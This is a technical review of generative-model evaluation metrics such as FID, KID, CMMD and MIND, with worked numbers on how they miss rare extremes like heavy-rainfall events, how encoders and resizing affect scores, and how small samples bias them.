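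CMMD, proposed by Jayasumana and colleagues, replaces the cubic kernel with a Gaussian one, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where x and y are the features of two images and σ = 10. The features come from CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. With this kernel the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so matching moments alone does not make it zero. In a two-dimensional example, they gradually split a bell curve into four clusters while keeping its mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0, while the kernel distance rose steadily.

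But a squared MMD above zero can still be tiny. If the real distribution is (1−ε)B + εR, where B is the bulk and R the rare group, and the generator produces only B, the two distributions differ by ε(R − B). Squared MMD is quadratic in that difference, so it equals ε² times the squared MMD between R and B. A Gaussian kernel takes values between 0 and 1, so the two within-set averages are at most 1 each, and the between-set average, which is subtracted, is at least 0. The squared MMD between R and B is therefore at most 2, and omitting the rare group produces a squared MMD of at most 2ε². For a group that makes up one case in a thousand, that is 0.000002, or 0.002 after CMMD's conventional multiplication by 1,000.

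The actual limit is lower still. As Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) note in *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, the CLIP features all have length 1. No two are therefore more than 2 apart, so with σ = 10 the kernel stays between 0.98 and 1, and the omission changes CMMD by at most 0.00004. For comparison, a full image generator and a deliberately weakened version of it scored 0.721 and 0.951. The kernel is almost a straight line over that range, so CMMD is in practice close to a comparison of means. Expanding the exponential gives second moments only 1/200 of the weight it gives means.

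The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) of Berthet and colleagues compares real and generated images along many random directions in feature space. For each direction, it records how far along that direction each image lies, sorts the real and generated values separately, and averages the squared gaps between values of equal rank. It then averages the results over all directions and multiplies by three times the number of features, which puts the score on roughly the same scale as FID. The underlying distance is zero only for identical distributions.

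If there is only one feature, comparing sorted real and generated values works well for detecting a missing group. The top 0.1% of real values lie around 10, while the top 0.1% of generated values average about 3.4. The squared gap is about 44, and because it applies to one sample in a thousand, the distance is 0.045. That is 18 times the Fréchet distance. As the missing group's share ε shrinks, this distance falls in proportion to ε, while the Fréchet distance falls in proportion to ε².

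A random direction among 2,048 features, however, has only a small component along any one of them. The group 10 standard deviations out on its own feature is typically about 0.2 standard deviations from the centre along a random direction, well inside the bulk of the distribution. Averaging over random directions leaves an equivalent shift of about 0.01.

MIND resists manipulation better than FID. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one picture and altered them imperceptibly to match the moments of real features. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and MIND to 31.1%. In another test, they mixed celebrity faces into ImageNet pictures in proportions from 1% to 10%. With at least 5,000 images, MIND ranked the mixtures by severity more reliably than FID. But even at 1%, the faces were ten times as common as the missing group, and the test added images instead of leaving them out.

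Tam and Engelhardt designed the embedded characteristic score (ECS) to be sensitive to tails. For a chosen number T, it maps each feature value x to the point at angle Tx on a circle of radius 1, then averages these points over all the images. This average is the characteristic function of the feature at T. The score is the distance between the real and generated averages, divided by T and averaged over the features. Tam and Engelhardt recommend values of T close to 0, where they say the characteristic function contains information about the tail.

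Mathematically, however, lowering T makes the score less sensitive to tails. As T approaches 0, the score approaches the average absolute difference between the feature means, which contains less information about tails than FID does. In Tam and Engelhardt's own simulation, comparing a normal distribution with a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives 0.129 at T = 1 and 0.055 at T = 0.5. The same formula gives 0.003 at T = 0.1. Chen likewise describes small T as emphasising differences in location and larger T as emphasising tails.

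Their theoretical argument relies on an inequality that uses the characteristic function near 0 to set an upper limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold. The inequality is correct but very loose. At 5 standard deviations, the limit is 5.2% for the normal distribution and 4.4% for the t distribution, even though the t distribution has the heavier tail.

Tam and Engelhardt applied the score to chest X-rays from a GAN, using anatomical measurements as features. The score was 0.021 at T = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, as one would expect if it mostly reflected differences in means. Plain histograms, not the score, showed that the generated images matched the centre of the real distribution of left–right lung ratios but lacked the outliers in its tail, which can be signs of disease.

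The equivalent shifts for the missing group, in standard deviations, are:

| Score | Only one feature | 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KID | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| CMMD | – | 0.01 |
| MIND | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| ECS, T = 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ECS, T = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a model misses a group that makes up a thousandth of the data and lies at a distance of 10 from the rest, the mean shifts by 0.01. With many features, the four replacements for FID detect little beyond this small shift, and FID, despite its faults, gives the missing group more weight than any of them. KID and MIND do much better on a single well-chosen quantity, such as total rainfall. Measures designed for tails usually work on a single quantity too.

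### Testing against chance

Chen proposes a different measure, ZID, which tests whether two sets of images differ by more than chance would produce. It pools the real and generated images, adds up the similarities among the real ones and among the generated ones, and then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to see what totals would arise by chance. If both totals are unusually high, the two sets lie in different places. If one is high and the other low, one set is more tightly packed. ZID repeats this with three definitions of similarity and bases its score mainly on the most extreme results.

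The noise images scored 17.2 on ZID, compared with 0.86 for held-out photographs. ZID can also show the direction of an error. In the image generator DiT-XL/2, raising a setting called guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. FID was worse both above and below a middle value of guidance, while ZID showed too much spread at low guidance and too little at high guidance.

In one test that comes close to addressing tails, Chen altered the kurtosis of real features, a measure of how heavy their tails are, while restoring the mean and covariance. ZID correctly ranked a mild and a severe alteration in all 100 pairs, while FID did so in 52 and KID in 48, about as good as guessing.

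But that alteration affected the whole feature distribution, and each set contained only 200 samples. A group that makes up one case in a thousand is absent from 82% of real sets of that size, and comparison with a set that lacks the group cannot reveal that a generator leaves it out. A real set needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group.

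## What the encoder can and cannot see

An extreme output affects FID only if it changes the features. If the encoder gives two images the same features, swapping one for the other does not change the mean or covariance. A generator could then replace every map of a 160 mm day with a map of a 60 mm day without changing its FID. The same is true of KID, CMMD, MIND and any other score computed from features, however well it compares distributions.

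### A network trained to name objects

Inception-v3 learned its features by classifying photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A photograph of a fox squirrel has the same label in sunshine or snow, so the network classifies better if its features change little with the weather. The task requires features that separate fox squirrels from other animals, but not one that measures how deep the snow is.

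FID is more likely to register a rare category than an extreme value. ImageNet has classes for elephants, so an elephant on a road probably changes the features a lot. Classifying ImageNet images doesn't require a feature for the depth of flood water. The features do carry some information of this kind, but only as a by-product. Lee and Kim found a direction in the features that partly followed brightness and weather.

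The features are also only one layer away from the class probabilities. That layer multiplies the 2,048 features by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and converts the totals into 1,000 probabilities, one per class. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They first mapped which parts of a picture influence FID. To do this, they computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated faces, added one more face, and measured how strongly FID responded to each of the 64 positions in the network's last grid of features.

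ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In pictures of faces, the areas that most influenced FID usually lay outside the face, on whatever object the network had chosen as its top class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. A generator that never produced a facial scar would probably get a better FID than one that produced bow ties too often or too rarely. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the influential areas were more often on the animal.

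The team then tried to improve FID without changing the generator or improving any images. They used StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, to generate 250,000 candidates for most data sets. They weighted the candidates so that the mean and covariance of their features came as close as possible to those of the real images, then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities.

| Subject | FID, random selection | FID, weighted selection | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
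|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

A fall of 60% would normally count as a breakthrough, but the selected images looked no better. The images with the largest weights and those with the smallest included good pictures and obvious failures in about equal proportions. KID, which uses the same encoder, fell by 87% to 96%, so comparing the distributions in a different way did not prevent this problem.

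Nobody selects images this way in practice, but something similar can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator builds on a network already trained on ImageNet, matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces while producing more distorted ones. This was probably because the discriminator steered the generator towards features that matter for ImageNet classes. When FID was computed with CLIP features instead, StyleGAN2 scored clearly better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following a single training run, and usually for comparing settings of the same model. They trust it less for comparing different kinds of models, which is how most papers use it.

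### Comparison with human judgement

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared FID with human judgement on a much larger scale in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, using images from 41 models trained on four data sets. Participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated. The researchers rated a model as more realistic the more often participants mistook its images for real ones.

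Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four data sets and did about as well as GAN images on the fourth, a set of faces. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Except on CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with people's error rates.

The team ruled out two other explanations. FID also penalises a lack of variety, so the diffusion models might have been realistic but repetitive. However, GigaGAN, which has a better FID, was much further from the real data in variety within each ImageNet class than most of the diffusion models. People might also have mistaken unusual pictures for fakes, which would count against any model that generates rare scenes. The team checked whether participants made more mistakes on rarer real photographs and found that this was not happening.

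Stein et al. (2023) proposed replacing Inception with DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large image collection without class labels. The resulting distance, FD-DINOv2, usually depends on the layout of the whole picture as well as its main objects. It agreed with human judgement much better than FID did. Changing the formula mattered far less, since the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the models in essentially the same order when the encoder was the same.

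However, this agreement was only about fidelity, because someone who sees one image at a time can't notice that a model never produces a certain kind of image. Stein and colleagues also found that FD-DINOv2 gives more weight to fidelity than to variety, because a diffusion model with its guidance turned up still scored very well despite losing variety.

### Six encoders instead of one

By 2026 the best generators had lower FIDs than real photographs. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are real pictures kept apart from the training set, have an FID of 1.68 against that training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, yet people can still tell their images from photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, therefore propose a ratio that uses real images as its baseline:

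FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

The validation images score exactly 1 with any encoder. FDr⁶ averages the ratio over six encoders: Inception-v3; ConvNeXt-v2, a newer network of the same general type; DINOv2; MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images; and CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn from captions.

| Images | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
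| Drift-L, pixel version | 1.43 | 10.51 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, retrained on three encoders | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| pMF-B, over-trained on Inception scores | 2.09 | 50.66 |

Drift-L's images are closer to the training set than real validation images are when measured by FID, but more than ten times as far away when measured by the six-encoder average. Fréchet distances are squared, so the unsquared distance is roughly three times as large.

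The last two rows come from generators that the team trained to reduce the Fréchet distance directly. They trained pMF-H using Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 together. For pMF-B, they deliberately over-optimised Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The resulting images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, at an FID of 2.09. At the usual learning rate, training pMF-B on Inception features alone improved its FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Training it on SigLIP2 features instead worsened its FID to 7.71 but produced better-structured objects and a lower FDr⁶ (5.85 against 10.81).

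A small human study supports the ratio over FID. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids, and they preferred real photographs to even the best generator's images.

Six encoders are also more likely than one to detect rare outputs, because an extreme that leaves one encoder's features unchanged may alter another's. But if only one encoder's features change, averaging cuts that encoder's contribution to a sixth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio still relies on means and covariances, so it shares FID's weakness in detecting small missing groups.

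### Small areas and fine detail

Newer encoders share some of Inception's weaknesses. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that training for recognition encourages features to ignore appearance, such as texture and sharpness, and that averaging over the whole picture hides local faults.

Averaging can hide an extreme that covers a small area. Each Inception feature is the mean of its values at 64 positions. Suppose one feature responds to heavy rain. A value of 64 at one position and 0 everywhere else gives a mean of 1, and so does a value of 1 at every position. That feature would therefore have the same value for a cloudburst over one town as for steady rain over the whole county, though other features may distinguish the two. Spatial FID, a variant that Borji describes, also uses features from an earlier layer, which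 preserve information about where things are in the picture.

Jia and colleagues instead turn each picture into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096 visual elements and compare how often each token occurs in real and generated images. They use the Hellinger distance, which gives rare elements much more weight than FID does. If a fraction ε of the real tokens are of kinds that the generator never produces, and the rest occur in the right proportions, the squared distance is

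1 − √(1 − ε) ≈ ε/2

A distance based on token counts falls in proportion to ε, while FID falls in proportion to ε². But this advantage depends on extremes having their own tokens. If a cloudburst consists of the same tokens as ordinary rain in a different arrangement, counting tokens will not reveal that it is missing.

In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing the fine detail in pictures only slightly changed the features of the usual encoders. They built their own encoder from the discriminator of a GAN trained on textures, then trained it further to find artificially degraded parts of photographs. Of the 12 models they tested, the generator RAR-XXL had the best FID (1.48, compared with 1.49 for real images) but came ninth on their texture score (0.98, compared with 0.11 for real images). A single intense cell in a rainfall map is also fine detail, so the usual encoders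 may respond weakly to it too, but this study used only photographs.

### Images that are not photographs

Researchers often change the encoder for other kinds of data. Borji lists Fréchet distances for video, audio and molecules. The video version uses a network trained to recognise human actions. In pathology, where the images are small tiles cut from tissue scans, researchers now routinely replace Inception with an encoder trained on tissue. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the score.

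One study split a collection of breast tissue scans in half and computed the Fréchet distance between the halves with six encoders. It then compared the collection with a public one and divided the result by the distance between the halves.

| Encoder | Distance between two halves | Distance to the public collection, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
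| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 |

The same comparison gives 5.9 with one encoder and 175.2 with another, so a raw distance can't be interpreted without knowing the encoder. Dividing it by the distance between two halves of one collection removes most of the difference in scale, but the resulting multiples still differ by more than two to one. Inception, trained on images of things like squirrels and vans, responded more strongly to the change of collection than three encoders trained on very large numbers of tissue images. Bhat and colleagues interpret the tissue encoders' lower multiples as insensitivity. The lower multiples could also partly reflect noisier estimates, since the distance between two halves of one collection is mostly sampling error.

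The choice of encoder also affected how generators compared. One generator of tissue images was clearly better than another with CONCH features (1.42 against 2.52 on the same kind of ratio), but the two were close with Inception or Phikon-v2 features.

Another experiment compared two collections that contained the same mix of tiles overall but distributed them among slides in opposite ways. A distance that pools all the tiles can't detect this difference, but with an encoder that produces one set of features for each whole slide, the distance rose about 320-fold. The same problem applies to rainfall extremes. If the encoder processes one hourly map at a time, a generator that scatters the wettest hours across the year gets the same score as one that puts them all in a single storm, though only the second would cause a flood.

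Weather maps pose a further problem because they have to be converted to images first. A rainfall map has one number per cell, in millimetres, while Inception takes three colour values per pixel, conventionally stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Whoever converts the map has to choose how much rain to show as white. If they choose 60 mm, every heavier total also becomes white, so Inception receives the same values for 160 mm of rain as for 60 mm.

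Training an encoder on the target data avoids the conversion to colours. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, used features from an autoencoder trained on rainfall. Such an encoder should respond to the patterns that matter in rainfall, but the only extremes it can learn from are those in the record.

### Peaks lost in resizing

Inception takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluation software first resizes the images it receives. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, explain that shrinking a picture properly means averaging neighbouring pixels over an area that grows with the amount of shrinking. Some popular software used a small, fixed area, which leaves jagged artefacts. When they shrank the same real faces from 1,024 pixels across with both methods, the FID between the two versions was 4.3. The resizing method therefore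 made more difference to FID than replacing real faces with StyleGAN2's generated ones, which gave an FID of 2.98.

Averaging is the right method for photographs, but it flattens local peaks. Take a map with 160 mm in one cell and 20 mm in every other, and shrink it to a quarter of its width and height. Each block of 16 cells becomes one cell containing their mean, and the block with the peak becomes

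(160 + 15 × 20) / 16 = 28.75 mm

A generator that spread the same rain evenly over the block would produce the same shrunken map. Averaging preserves total rainfall, so little is lost if a study defines extremes by the total over the map, but most of the peak is lost if it defines them by the heaviest rain in any cell. Keeping every fourth cell in each direction instead of averaging would preserve the 160 mm in only one case out of 16.

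This happens only when maps are larger than the encoder's input. Maps of 64 by 64 cells need enlarging, which doesn't average peaks away this way. But developers often also shrink their data before training to save computing time. The peaks are then missing from both the generated maps and the reference set, so comparing the two can't reveal the loss.

Parmar and colleagues also found that changes nobody can see can raise FID sharply. Saving real faces as JPEG files at a common default quality gave an FID of about 21. FID is most sensitive to shifts that the whole set shares, and compression alters every picture in a similar way, so the score can be high even though the features barely respond to fine detail.

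### Extremes mapped close to ordinary cases

Even if a peak reaches the encoder intact, the encoder may map it to features similar to those of an ordinary case. This is a particular risk for encoders trained on the target data, because that data contains few extremes.

The most direct measurement comes from *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021), in which Yang, Zha and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. They grouped the photographs by age, computed the mean and variance of the features in each group, and compared every group with the 30-year-olds, one of the largest. Groups between 25 and 35 were very similar to it, as expected, but so were those between 0 and 6, for which the training set had very few photographs. By this measure, 30-year-olds resembled one-year-olds more than 17-year-olds. The paper attributes this to the shortage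 of data on small children, which led the network to give them features typical of the most common ages.

The result is relevant to FID, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one network trained to predict a number. The comparison also used cosine similarity, which ignores differences in the overall size of the features, but a Fréchet distance would include them. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) gives a related example, in which a model trained on shellfish measurements predicted only values from 5 to 10 and did badly on the rare values of 15 or more. This example concerns the model's predictions, which can fail even when its features are informative. Neither study computed a Fréchet distance or used weather data.

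Convolutional networks such as Inception might place an unprecedented storm far from everything else in feature space, rather than close to familiar storms, because their features can keep growing as the input values grow.

Where the effect does occur, it makes a weak signal much weaker. Omitting a group that makes up one case in a thousand and lies 10 standard deviations from the rest adds 0.0025 to the Fréchet distance. If the encoder places the same group only 3 standard deviations away, the formula gives

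(0.001 × 3)² + (√(1 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 3²) − 1)² ≈ 0.00003

or about 85 times less. That is nearly as small as the penalty for omitting a group ten times rarer that the encoder places at the full distance.

Before relying on an encoder, developers can test whether its features respond to extreme rainfall. They can multiply the rainfall in real maps by 1.5, 2 and 3, and plot how far the features move each time. If the features stop moving beyond a certain amount of rain, distances computed from them can't be used to distinguish a generator that produces heavier storms from one that doesn't.

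## Sample size and the choice of reference images

Even with an encoder that responds well to extremes, researchers have to estimate the means and covariances of its features from a limited number of images. This makes FID too high on average, and the excess grows as the number of images falls. Computing FID on the extremes alone is therefore an unreliable way to address its weakness on tails, because there are few extreme images.

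### Why small samples score too high

Suppose a generator is perfect and a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both real and generated images, so the true distance is 0. In a sample of n generated images, the mean is typically off by about 1/√n and the standard deviation by about 1/√(2n). FID squares these errors, so errors in either direction raise the score. The average score is about 1/n + 1/(2n) = 1.5/n, or 0.015 with 100 images.

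With d features, each of the d means again adds 1/n. If the features are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with standard deviation 1, each distinct entry in the covariance matrix adds 1/(2n). This includes the covariances whose true value is 0, because a finite sample always contains some chance correlation. The matrix has (d² + d)/2 distinct entries, so a perfect generator scores on average about

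(d² + d)/(4n) + d/n

For 128 features, the formula gives 0.85 with 5,000 images and 17 with 250. It is a second-order approximation, which drops powers of the estimation errors above the square. It gets less accurate as n approaches d, and at n = 250 the exact average is nearer 18. It also assumes that the real mean and covariance are known exactly.

For 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the formula gives an excess of 21. In practice the excess is well below 1, because Inception features vary less than the formula assumes and many of them are correlated.

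### One design, two rankings

Chong and Forsyth (2019) show in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the excess differs between generators, so it can change their rankings. They treat FID as a curved function of estimated averages. Close to the true values, such a function is a straight line plus a small curved part. Errors in the estimates cancel on average in the straight-line part, but the curved part depends on the square of the error and leaves an excess of about K/n. K differs between generators because it depends on how much each generator's features vary.

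They computed FID at many sample sizes for four kinds of GAN and plotted it against 1/n. The points lay close to straight lines, as K/n predicts, but the slopes differed greatly between GANs. Those GANs generated different kinds of images, so nobody would have ranked them against each other. It is more worrying that sample size also changed the ranking of two GANs with the same design, trained separately. The first had the lower FID at one size, the two were about equal at another, and the second had the lower FID at a third.

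Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal that the FID is too high, because every run contains the same excess. Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, the FID of one StyleGAN model averaged 4.33 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

Under the formula above, a flawed generator can score better than a perfect one. Suppose the flawed generator's 128 features all lie 5% closer to their averages than the perfect generator's. Its true distance is 128 × 0.05² = 0.32. But its features vary less, so its sampling errors are smaller and its excess is about 5% lower, which outweighs the 0.32 when the excess is large enough.

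| Generated images | Perfect generator | Generator 5% too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| 700 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 1.13 |

Below about 700 images, the generator with the weaker extremes gets the better score.

### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no formula applied to a fixed number of samples gives the right FID on average for every distribution. Suppose each sample comes from one distribution with probability α and from another the rest of the time. The average of any score computed from n samples is then a polynomial in α of degree at most n. FID contains a square root, so in general it isn't a polynomial in α, and the average score can't equal it for every mixture. KID has no square root and has an unbiased estimate.

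FID can still be corrected approximately. Chong and Forsyth generate 50,000 images and compute FID on 15 subsets, ranging from 5,000 images to all 50,000. They plot the scores against 1/n, where n is the number of images, and fit a straight line. The line's value at 1/n = 0, which they call FID∞, estimates the score for infinitely many images. To test the method, they use 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions are very close to the measured values.

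The simplest version needs only two subsets, one twice as large as the other. The corrected score is twice the FID of the larger subset minus the FID of the smaller. In the example with 128 features, the perfect generator scores about 8.5 with 500 images and 17 with 250, so its corrected score is 2 × 8.5 − 17 = 0.

In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how accurate such corrections can be when the features are normally distributed and the real mean and covariance are known. They proved that the excess in ordinary FID can reach the order of d²/n. Random variation between samples is much smaller, so the excess is the main source of error when there are many features.

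FID∞ removes the part of the excess proportional to 1/n and leaves an error of order d³/n². The team's first new method, VALE, fits a curve instead of a straight line, so it can also remove the parts proportional to 1/n² and higher powers of 1/n. VALE gives more weight to the larger subsets, whose scores are less noisy.

Their other method, RTD, multiplies independent estimates instead of squaring a single noisy one, which would give too high a value on average. It uses a first batch of images to get a rough covariance matrix, writes the remaining error as a series of products, and estimates the factors of each product from separate batches.

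To keep the error constant as the number of features, d, grows, the number of images must grow in proportion to d² for ordinary FID, d^1.5 for FID∞, and d for RTD. The team proved that no method can do this with slower growth than d.

Removing only the 1/n part of the bias can overcorrect. In a simulation with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, ordinary FID averaged 37.9. Straight-line extrapolation gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. RTD gave 4.9.

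The team then tested the methods on seven ImageNet generators. For each one, they used 300,000 images to estimate the true FID and separate sets of up to 50,000 to measure the error. The table gives the average error with Inception features.

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE, second order | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
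| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RTD is the most accurate with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000, probably because the first batch is then too small to estimate the covariance matrix even roughly. Second-order VALE with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000.

These results also suggest that Chong and Forsyth go too far when they advise against ever comparing generators by ordinary FID. At 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the seven generators, so FID was too high by nearly the same amount for all of them. Variation this small could not explain a difference of half a point between two such models, but it could explain one of a few hundredths. At 10,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.13.

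### FID on the extremes alone

Ordinary FID gives little weight to a missing tail because most samples come from the bulk of the distribution. Computing FID on only the real and generated samples above some threshold removes the bulk but leaves few samples to compare. A set of 50,000 samples has only 500 above the 99th percentile and 50 above the 99.9th.

Five hundred images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. The estimated matrix has variance in at most 499 independent directions and zero variance in the remaining 1,549 or more, however much the features really vary there. With 50 images, it has zero variance in at least 1,999 directions.

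The second-order formula doesn't hold when n is smaller than d, but a lower limit is easy to calculate. For 2,048 uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1, the measured FID between two identical distributions would average at least 2,070 with 500 images and at least 3,460 with 50. For comparison, the total variance of the features is 2,048.

The excess is smaller for real features but still large. The 512 real photographs in Chen's *What FID Hides* had an FID of 58.6. A perfect generator might therefore score around 60 on its top 1%, which would normally suggest a poor model. The score could be lower if extreme images resemble one another more than ordinary photographs do.

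A developer can easily reduce the error on the generated side by generating more maps, for example by making five million and keeping the wettest 50,000. But the number of real extremes is fixed, and errors in their estimated mean and covariance raise the score in the same way. With 128 features and 250 extremes on each side, the errors from both sides together add about 34 to the score. Generating more extremes removes only the generated side's half, leaving about 17.

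The corrections don't solve this either. Chen and colleagues assume that the real mean and covariance are known, which is reasonable for 1.2 million ImageNet photographs but not for a few hundred storms. Applying the extrapolation to the real data would require several subsets of real extremes, and Chong and Forsyth use no subset smaller than 5,000.

Another approach is to measure the excess and allow for it. Bhat and colleagues compare real images with other real images as a baseline, using the same number of images as in the comparison they want to make. Similarly, one half of the real extremes could be compared with the other half, and then with an equal number of generated extremes. This cancels the excess that the two comparisons share, but not the part that depends on the generator. As the example of the narrow generator shows, a model with weak extremes could then score better than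 the real data.

Reducing the number of features helps much more. With 250 images and a known reference, cutting the features from 128 to 8 reduces the excess from 17 to 0.1. A Fréchet distance on extremes is therefore feasible for a few well-chosen measurements, such as total rainfall and the size of the wet area.

*Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports FID separately for the rare classes of ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. Two training methods had similar FIDs overall, 28.4 and 27.0, but their scores on the rare classes were much further apart, at 48.5 and 37.0. The rare-class scores can be compared with each other but not with the overall scores, because the reference images and the number of images differ.

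The full ImageNet can serve as the reference for ImageNet-LT because the rare classes were made rare artificially, and the full dataset has hundreds more photographs of each. Because 100-year floods are rare in reality, there is no larger archive of them to use as a reference.

### Real photographs in place of generated ones

Vashist and colleagues measured the FID between random sets of real photographs and the whole ImageNet training set, and got 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000.

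Nearly all of this is excess caused by the finite sample size. If the score were exactly proportional to 1/n, it would fall from 4.13 to 1.38 with 30,000 photographs and to 0.83 with 50,000. The measured scores were close to these values.

Vashist and colleagues conclude that a low FID is not sufficient evidence that a model has learned the full distribution. They are right, and this matters most for rare scenes. But their test doesn't show how FID responds to poor coverage, because a random set contains every kind of scene in about the right proportion. FID fell from 4.13 to 0.85 because the larger sets gave better estimates of the mean and covariance, and it would have fallen in much the same way if they had contained no new kinds of scene.

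Their other tests change the mixture of photographs deliberately. Each set below contains 50,000 real images.

| Set of real images | FID |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally, no repeats | 0.76 |
| 10,000 different images, five copies of each | 3.47 |
| 100 classes made twice as common as they should be | 1.32 |
| The same 100 classes made five times as common | 7.72 |
| Only 500 of the 1,000 classes | 7.80 |
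| Only 100 of the 1,000 classes | 35.46 |

FID clearly detects the loss of half the classes, but it is much less sensitive to errors in frequency. Making a tenth of the classes twice as common raises FID by 0.56, about as much as using 30,000 photographs instead of 50,000. A generator that produced twice as many floods as it should would be badly wrong for an insurer's purposes.

The row with copies shows that a generator that had memorised 10,000 representative photographs and returned them at random would score about 3.5. That is better than the scores in the same paper for the GAN BigGAN (6.67) and the newer LlamaGen-L (4.13).

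These tests all remove at least half of the classes, so the results can't show what happens when a generator leaves out one image in a thousand.

### How the reference set changes the score

The same change to a generator can improve its FID against one set of real images and worsen it against another. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for six reference sets, using eight settings from 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved individual images, as measured by ImageReward. As the images improved, FID fell for the two sets of faces but rose for ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, which contain many kinds of scene.

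To find out why, they compared FID with precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. The table shows how much of the variation in FID across the eight settings is explained by a straight-line relationship with precision and with recall separately, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Reference set | Precision | Recall |
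|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| MJHQ-30K (images from the generator Midjourney) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Flickr30K (everyday photographs) | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.68 | 0.83 |

FID mostly follows precision on the face sets, whose features are tightly concentrated, but follows recall more closely on the three varied sets. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, or the Fréchet distance with KID, did not remove the dependence on the reference set.

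A simple model in the paper suggests one reason. It assumes that the real features vary with standard deviation 1 in some directions and not at all in others, then adds random noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. The noise adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the distance for each direction in which the real features don't vary, but only (√1.01 − 1)² ≈ 0.000025, about 400 times less, for each direction in which they do. The same flaw therefore adds more to the distance when the reference set varies in fewer directions. The model doesn't explain why FID moves in opposite directions on different sets, as Lee and Pak acknowledge.

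The evidence that concentration is the cause is only suggestive. It comes from six reference sets and one generator, Stable Diffusion, which may simply be better at some subjects than others. MJHQ-30K also doesn't fit the pattern well. By Lee and Pak's measure of density, its features are less concentrated than those of ImageNet or COCO, yet FID on it follows precision.

If the pattern holds for weather, FID on a set of rainfall maps could mostly measure fidelity. Most days are dry or nearly dry, so the features of these maps are probably concentrated. A generator could then lower its FID by making ordinary days look more realistic, even if it produced fewer kinds of storm.

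A reference set may also contain none of the extremes. If a 160 mm day occurs on average once in 1,000 days, 37% of 1,000-day records won't include one. If the rain gauge had recorded a dry day instead of the 160 mm day, a generator with the correct frequency of 160 mm days would be at a Fréchet distance of 2.06 mm² from the record, while one that never produced such a day could score 0.

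## How reconstruction loss is computed

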